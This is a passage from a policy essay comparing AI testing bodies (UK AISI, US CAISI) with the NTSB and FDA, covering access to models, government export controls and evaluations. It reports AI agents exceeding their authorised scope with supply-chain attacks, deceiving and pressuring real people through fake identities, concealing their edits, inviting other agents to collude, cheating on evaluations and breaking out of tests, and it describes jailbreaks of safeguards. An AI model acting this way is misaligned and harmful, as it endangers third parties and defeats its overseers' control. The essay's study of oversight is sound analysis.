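The board also needs another body to have the power to act. The FAA could close a helicopter route, and Congress could order railroads to install equipment. When the regulator refuses and Congress is not interested, the board can do little except repeat its recommendations. In July 2026, Homendy complained that many of the serious safety gaps behind the Washington collision were no closer to being fixed (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

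### Two dismissals

In May 2025, the Trump administration dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair. Experts could not remember a similar firing at the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). On March 6, 2026, the administration dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been a public face of the investigation into the Washington collision. Both men had signed the report on helicopter routes.

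The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. He denied this and called his removal "a political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). Congress was then arguing over ADS-B In, and Inman had recently questioned whether the technology was ready, but there is no public evidence that this was why he lost his job. The White House said it removed Brown because of his performance, and Brown has challenged his dismissal in court.

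The board's statute lets a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter ended such protections at independent agencies. If that applies to the NTSB, a president could dismiss a member over a vote the president disliked. The board is also short of members. Michael Graham, Brown's successor as vice chair, announced his retirement in August 2026, which could leave only three of the five seats filled (Ryan, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, 2026).

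The board does not seem to have softened its findings so far. It criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing a month after Brown was dismissed, and Homendy made her complaint about the lack of progress four months after Inman was dismissed. But the board's reputation could suffer even if its work stays as good, because people who dislike a finding can now suggest that the members who approved it were afraid of losing their jobs.

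## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to compel anyone to cooperate, unlike the NTSB, which can subpoena documents even from a company that resented its last report. AISI tests only the models that developers agree to give it, and for part of autumn 2026 it reportedly could not get some of the newest ones. It describes itself as the first state-backed organization of its kind, so it has one of the longest records from which to judge whether technical skill alone can influence AI developers.

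### Testing by consent

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff work for a minister, unlike the NTSB's members, who have their own statute and fixed terms. The government set AISI up to supply evidence, and in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* ministers promised research that would inform policy and "provide technical tools for governance and regulation".

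AISI has voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that let it test models before release and with some safeguards switched off. Someone testing a released model through an ordinary account would face filters that block many dangerous requests. AISI tells the developers what it finds so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models that it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones.

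AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. In July 2026, it and the US testing center jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of one such model, Kimi K3. But the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI estimated that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI lost its agreements with developers, it might therefore see new dangers several months late.

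AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times feature, puts its government funding at £360 million, or about $480 million, compared with roughly $10 million for the American center in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than these totals suggest.

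### Recruits, software and imitators

When AISI's first chair joined the government in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The government hired them even though it pays less than technology companies. These staff give AISI technical standing, much as clinical pharmacologists did for the FDA.

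In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, free to the public. Inspect supplies common code that evaluators need to give a model tasks, let it use tools such as a web browser, hold a conversation with it over many turns and score the results. It can also have a second model do the scoring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US.

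Inspect gives AISI a little of what Carpenter called conceptual power, because evaluators who share its software are likely to build and report their tests in similar ways. But evaluators still have to decide which dangers to look for and what results should worry them. The FDA's three phases of trials settled much more, and drug companies could not ignore them, whereas evaluators who dislike Inspect can use other software.

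AISI has also tried to influence how developers argue that a model is safe. In 2024 it began publishing work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and has since produced templates for them. This work has no legal force either, so its influence depends on whether developers find it useful.

AISI's published evaluations probably did more for its reputation, though it published few at first. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations, although AISI had by then tested 22 models without naming them and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of fears that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety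 testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This is limited evidence of the institute's reputation, because Britain promoted the idea at international summits, and a government can create an institute to show that it takes AI seriously without thinking much about whose institute it is copying. The use of Inspect is better evidence, because engineers have less reason to adopt software they think is bad.

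### What developers do with the findings

Xander Davies leads a team at AISI that attacks models' safeguards. The team had recently extracted hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours when Davies told The New York Times how developers respond to such results: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." By then, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

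OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its voluntary work with the British and American bodies led to "real-world security improvements". The work included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and quick exchanges about how to fix the weaknesses testers found.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report for 2025 to 2026, write that AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. Developers may have fixed only some of them.

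In December 2025, AISI reported that its testers were taking longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. The time needed had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Developers had clearly improved their safeguards, and AISI had been telling them where the safeguards failed. But developers also employ their own testers and have their own reasons to prevent misuse, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement AISI caused.

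Everyone who describes these fixes has a stake in them. AISI has to justify its budget, and a developer can easily look responsible by saying it fixed what a government tester found. Developers choose which findings to mention in their system cards, and they have a good security reason to leave out the details. They might also have made the same fixes without AISI, because their own staff could have found the same faults a little later.

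Better evidence would need dated records. AISI could log the date it reported each weakness, and the developer could record whether its staff already knew about it and when they fixed it. An auditor could then count the fixes that depended on AISI. AISI could publish the totals without describing any weakness, much as the NTSB publishes how many of its recommendations it has closed.

The public record may also understate AISI's influence. A developer that expects AISI to attack a model's safeguards has a reason to strengthen them before handing the model over, just as Merck dropped many of its drugs before the FDA could reject them. A list of AISI's findings would not include these changes.

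### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are the best documented case in which to look for an effect. AISI tested the model before OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, and published detailed results on September 28.

AISI ran the tests in a simulation and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, although that software was outside the scope of the test. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit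 the test to the local systems it had listed, but Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet.

AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. Astra is also the more capable model, so it may have completed more attacks partly because it is better at them.

OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be right, because the tasks were different. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's results would not have known that the newer model did worse in some conditions.

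OpenAI released Astra anyway. It probably knew what AISI had found, since *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst note from Futurum Group, discusses AISI's finding alongside those in the system card. OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards that address the problem, including a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. However, OpenAI says it based this system on one it already used internally. It had tightened its internal controls after July, when its own agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September 29 OpenAI had logged six revisions to the system card and described none of them as a response to AISI.

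OpenAI then scrapped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had reported a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra, so its findings may have made OpenAI more cautious. But OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, and it already knew from the Hugging Face break-in that its agents could exceed their instructions.

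No developer seems to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI. The Astra case suggests that a developer can receive an unwelcome finding, decide that its other safeguards are adequate and go ahead with the release.

### Agents that attacked real people

On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent working on a cybersecurity exercise had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It disclosed the incident on August 4, according to Cyber Daily.

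AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who decide what code the project accepts, then used fake identities to pressure one of them to approve its own code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

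AISI admitted that its own choices had contributed. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs live, so the behaviour, which began on July 25, continued until the alert three days later. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

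In April, AISI had described how an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, identified AISI by name despite some countermeasures. On July 21, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers, but AISI already knew that agents would use routes its staff had not intended.

The public response to AISI losing control of its own test was mild, though such a failure could damage a testing body's technical reputation. Anthropic thanked AISI for its "leadership on this incident", and OpenAI called for developers and outside evaluators to improve testing environments together, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly".

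None of them was neutral, since both companies had recently disclosed failures in their own cyber tests and Narayan's department runs AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organizations on defending their networks, was less forgiving. It published a warning from its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", though he did not single out AISI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

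AISI may have protected its reputation by disclosing the incident itself. It published its mistakes a week after discovering them and said it intended to have METR, a private evaluator, review the incident independently. With the 737 MAX, by contrast, investigators had to piece together what went wrong from internal documents and whistleblowers.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed its test design, and was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). NCSC helped with the changes. The incident also seems to have influenced what AISI tests for. Its simulations of GPT-6 Astra looked for the same kind of attack, including the use of fake identities, without putting any real programmers at risk.

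### Access lost and returned

In September AISI began to lose access to models, for reasons not obviously connected to the quality of its work. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express. Five months earlier, AISI had been the only foreign government body that Anthropic gave access to the first Mythos. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models earlier in the year, which is a plausible but unconfirmed reason.

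On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico relied on unnamed sources, although a senior US official defended the policy to its reporters, saying "they're American companies". Neither company had answered questions about the report when Kelly (2026) covered it in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The public could already use these models, so AISI would mainly have lost the chance to test them earlier and without their safeguards.

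On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its policy. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model AISI had received, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He spoke of working with the US to "retain" access. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

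Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter.

Diplomacy seems to have ended it. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

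### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

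The result applies less to real companies than the headline figures suggest. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows defence for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI disclosed the error, but this was its second cyber test in five months with a setup mistake.

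NCSC, which had helped review the design of the network, gave the clearest response. It told British organizations to reassess their resilience and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Neither NCSC nor AISI can force most companies to follow this advice, and it is too early to know how many will. Still, AISI's findings can influence organizations that never deal with it, as long as it remains free to publish them, a freedom its American counterpart lost in June.

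The test also provides some evidence, though from a single case, that a body that depends on developers' consent can publish harsh findings without losing access. AISI published embarrassing results about GPT-6 Astra in September but was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra without the protections against cyberattacks that OpenAI builds into the public version.

### Earned or on loan

AISI's supporters can argue that it earned its influence through skill. Developers gave it unreleased models and removed safeguards for its tests, although they had no legal duty to cooperate. By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the monitors that leading companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI. Companies kept working with it after the July incident, and testing resumed once the White House no longer objected. If developers had cooperated only for appearances, the White House's request would have given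 them an excuse to stop.

But the developers have given up little by cooperating so far. AISI cannot delay a release, its findings help developers fix their products, and a test by a respected government body is good publicity. Nobody has yet seen what a leading developer would do if AISI asked it to make an expensive change it did not already want. The US government, by contrast, reportedly got OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from AISI just by asking, as it had persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June.

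AISI's skill probably explains why developers choose to work with AISI when they are free to choose, and may explain why British ministers thought its access worth lobbying for. But skill did not protect that access when the US government wanted to see the models first. Even if AISI earned its reputation, another government can interrupt its access for reasons unrelated to its work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ending AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill would take legislation. Some British politicians have pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly. In October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and ensure that they could be properly reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.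 Such reviews could resemble the NTSB's investigations, but a duty to report incidents would not by itself let AISI test a model before release.

Even a legal right to test models might not let the Institute impose its methods on foreign developers. The FDA could impose its methods on foreign companies because they needed the American market. Britain is a much smaller market for AI, and a developer that received conflicting instructions from the British and American governments would probably follow the American ones and release its model in Britain later, if at all.

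Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it develop Inspect into an industry standard and help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. Ministers would have to approve this because it would widen AISI's remit beyond research. But British buyers, including the government, could then insist on tests that met AISI's requirements, which would give developers who wanted their business a reason to care what AISI thought.

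## The US AI testing center and the White House

AISI's skill could not protect its access to models from officials in Washington. Those officials have a testing body of their own, the Commerce Department center now called CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in the capital, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what their developers intend. Despite this talent, the center had only a small part in the decisions when the government intervened in the release of two companies' leading models in June 2026.

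### From safety to standards

The Commerce Department announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. This made a new body with no record of its own part of a respected agency.

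In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, but California's legislature was passing a bill that week that would impose safety duties on AI developers. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks, so a federal testing agreement fit its position. Later that year the institute and AISI jointly tested new models from both companies and published the results.

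In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assess foreign models.

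OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the center even though the new administration had little interest in regulating them. If they had signed agreements only to prevent a law, they should have started to lose interest at that point. Their continued cooperation suggests that they found the tests useful, or at least little burden.

### What the center found

In 2025, OpenAI described the center's clearest success. The center's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

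Nobody had threatened OpenAI, so the company seems to have acted because it trusted the technical finding. This was also an easy case, because the repair was quick and no company wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts.

The center's work on Chinese models was meant for other audiences. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. In a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator said such findings help businesses avoid unsafe products. But the findings also suited a government that wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones, so they don't show that the center could publish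 something embarrassing about an American developer.

Much less evidence is available for 2026. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the center found. The center may have found fewer vulnerabilities, as it has under a third of AISI's staff. It may also have tested for things that neither the government nor the developers wanted to describe in public. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

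### A bad spring

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The deletion didn't itself cancel the agreements, and there is no sign that the testing stopped.

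Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Internal testing could continue. Budd asked the White House on June 30 to let the center publish again, and members of Congress asked more questions in August.

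The halt did not cover everything the center writes. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls without being told to. It wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to ExecutiveGov. The practices, which draw on the center's experience of testing models securely, include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. So the center could still advise developers on how to respond when a test goes wrong, even though it could not publish how a particular model had performed.

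By then the center had its current name, which added an S to its acronym. Trump had decided in September that artificial intelligence should be called "super intelligence", and an executive order directed agencies to use the term in official communications.

News reports disagree about the center's budget because they count different things. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the regular allocation of $10 million a year, which it says is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times the $15 million. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

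### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for 90 days' access instead of 30.

The order gave the main technical job to other agencies. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for early access to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, some officials believed the order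 assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd. The NSA has world-class experts on hacking and good reasons for secrecy, but the order made sharing optional, and developers can't fix weaknesses that the testers keep secret. The testers' influence through trust also depends on telling developers what they found.

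### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on Friday, June 12. The president agreed that it was a problem, according to Sy and Hudgins's PBS broadcast, and his team imposed export controls the same day.

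Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the national-security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the two models it covered. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying because it was legally binding.

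Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When the request became an order, the company complied within hours. This is an unusually clean comparison of a request and an order because the company, government and model were the same.

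The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted.

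An expert government tester would have been the natural choice to settle this, and the center seems to have tested the model only days before the order. Officials also briefed Fall on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders.

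The center did more to help end the dispute. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The center tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

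It is hard to say how much the tests mattered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that the center reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, so it played some part in the outcome. Officials may have needed a technical reason to back down, which the center could supply. But Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to restore access. Lutnick's notice of withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cites an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office. That office could have relied on the center's tests, but the quoted passage does not mention them. Only Anthropic has described the center's conclusions, and its description is very flattering to itself.

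If the center did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion did not stop the government from forcing Fable offline three days after its release. Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch. FDA approval is valuable to a drug company partly because the agency does not usually reverse it within days. A developer has less reason to seek a good result from an evaluator if officials elsewhere can ignore it.

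### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to users the government approved. The wider release followed in July. According to Transformer, the center was peripheral to both the delay and the approval.

The order against Anthropic may have affected OpenAI in the way the paper-mill fines affected neighbouring mills. Before June 12, a developer could reasonably have thought the administration would never pull a leading model off the market. Afterwards, it knew officials could do so in an afternoon, without having to publish their evidence. It was then much riskier for OpenAI to refuse a request that Anthropic had felt able to refuse.

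| 2026 | What officials did | What the developer did | The center's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 12 | Asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Refused | Had apparently tested the model |
| June 12 | Imposed export controls | Took Fable and Mythos offline | Little influence on the decision |
| By June 26 | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Limited the release | Peripheral |
| June 30 | Lifted the export controls | Restored Fable the next day | Had tested the old and new safeguards |

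Other explanations are possible. OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, and it may have thought the request more reasonable. Both companies were preparing to go public and wanted to avoid a fight. Anthropic also relied on federal contracts, and the Defense Department had already labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. But most of these explanations also depend on what officials could do to a company, and none depends much on respect for the center.

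The comparison is incomplete because there is no record of the center itself asking a developer to delay or withdraw a model. Developers might have agreed if it had. The summer's events show only that developers gave up something valuable when people who could impose sanctions asked them to, and that the center's opinion was neither necessary nor sufficient to make them do so.

Anthropic's later behaviour shows that a sanction can also help evaluators. When it announced Fable's return, the company promised government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that it wanted to avoid a repeat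 of June 12. Bove read the announcement the same way. The promises were to "designated government partners", so the government could give the access to the NSA instead of the center.

### A framework that nobody published

A White House official said in early August that the testing framework ordered in June had been finished on time. The government did not publish it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of tests for whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and says discussions about the next steps were still under way.

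The government has legitimate reasons to keep some details of the testing secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. Neither reason requires the government to hide who does the testing, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, or how a company can dispute the result.

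Secrecy also removes most of the conceptual power a good test could have. Drug companies reorganized themselves around the FDA's three phases because they knew what the phases were, and for the same reason university departments could teach them and foreign regulators could copy them. If a threshold is classified, developers outside the program can't design models with it in mind, and foreign testing bodies can't adopt it.

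Developers have started to supply the missing terms themselves. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. In its proposal a jailbreak is more serious if it:

- gives an attacker abilities well beyond those of existing tools, including weaker models
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little skill or effort to turn into a real attack
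- is easy for other people to find.

The list is sensible, but it also repeats the argument Anthropic made in its defence in June. On the company's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two points, because other models could do the same things and the technique was narrow. If officials adopt the scale, they will be judging developers by criteria that a developer wrote while in dispute with those officials. A respected public evaluator could have proposed the scale instead. The center had the expertise, but at the time it couldn't even publish its model assessments.

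### Are threats a good way to regulate?

The legal scholar Tim Wu defended this style of government in "Agency Threats", a 2011 Duke Law Journal article. By threats he meant the informal ways officials tell an industry what they might do, such as warning letters, speeches and private meetings. Most legal scholars disliked such threats because they avoid the procedures that apply to formal rules. Noah's complaint about the FDA's "arm-twisting" is an example of this criticism.

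Wu argued that the right method depends on the state of the industry. When a technology is new and the facts are changing quickly, a formal rule is slow to write and may be wrong by the time it takes effect. It is then hard to repeal, partly because companies have arranged their business around it. Doing nothing can be just as bad, because harmful practices become entrenched. A threat lets officials influence an industry while they are still learning about it, and they can easily drop it if they turn out to be wrong. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

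Advanced AI fits his description about as well as any industry could. Anthropic lost Fable within a week of releasing it, and no legislature could have written a rule about that jailbreak in time. The request to OpenAI lasted only a few weeks. If GPT-5.6 had been dangerous, the delay would have been a precaution with little downside.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw the same events as "a licensing system in disguise". The June order says it should not be read as a licensing regime, but Cato thinks companies now expect retaliation if they stay out of the voluntary tests. Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that the informal version is worse because a licensing law would at least require public reasons and some form of appeal. After the government had withheld these models and let them return, nobody outside knew why it had first considered them too dangerous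 and later safe enough.

The Fable case doesn't quite fit Cato's account of retaliation, because Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch and still lost its product. That is more worrying than punishment only for refusing tests, which a company can avoid by taking them. Cato is also rather generous in crediting the FDA with due process and predictable outcomes. As Noah showed, the FDA has relied on informal pressure for decades, and drug companies have been afraid to complain about it.

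Wu justifies a threat as a way for officials to act before they know enough to write a rule. A threat therefore works best if officials use the time to learn and then say what they have learned. To its credit, the administration finished a framework within two months. But it kept the framework secret and stopped its own testers from publishing, so the industry learned little about what officials would object to next time. A threat can reasonably substitute for a rule for a while, but companies still need to be able to guess what it requires.

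### What the Constitution forbids

American courts restrict informal threats when officials use them to suppress speech. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books, and four publishers sued.

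The commission argued that it had only given advice, since it had no power to ban a book or punish anyone. The Court ruled against it because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats. A body without formal powers can therefore violate the Constitution if people have good reason to fear what its allies will do.

The Court applied this principle again in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurers over policies they sold through the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's First Amendment claim proceed, holding that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce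 a private party to punish or suppress speech they dislike.

Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Some of these factors would weigh fairly strongly toward treating the GPT-5.6 request as coercion. The government had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a model offline, and OpenAI complied while objecting. But nobody has produced evidence that an official told OpenAI what would happen if it refused.

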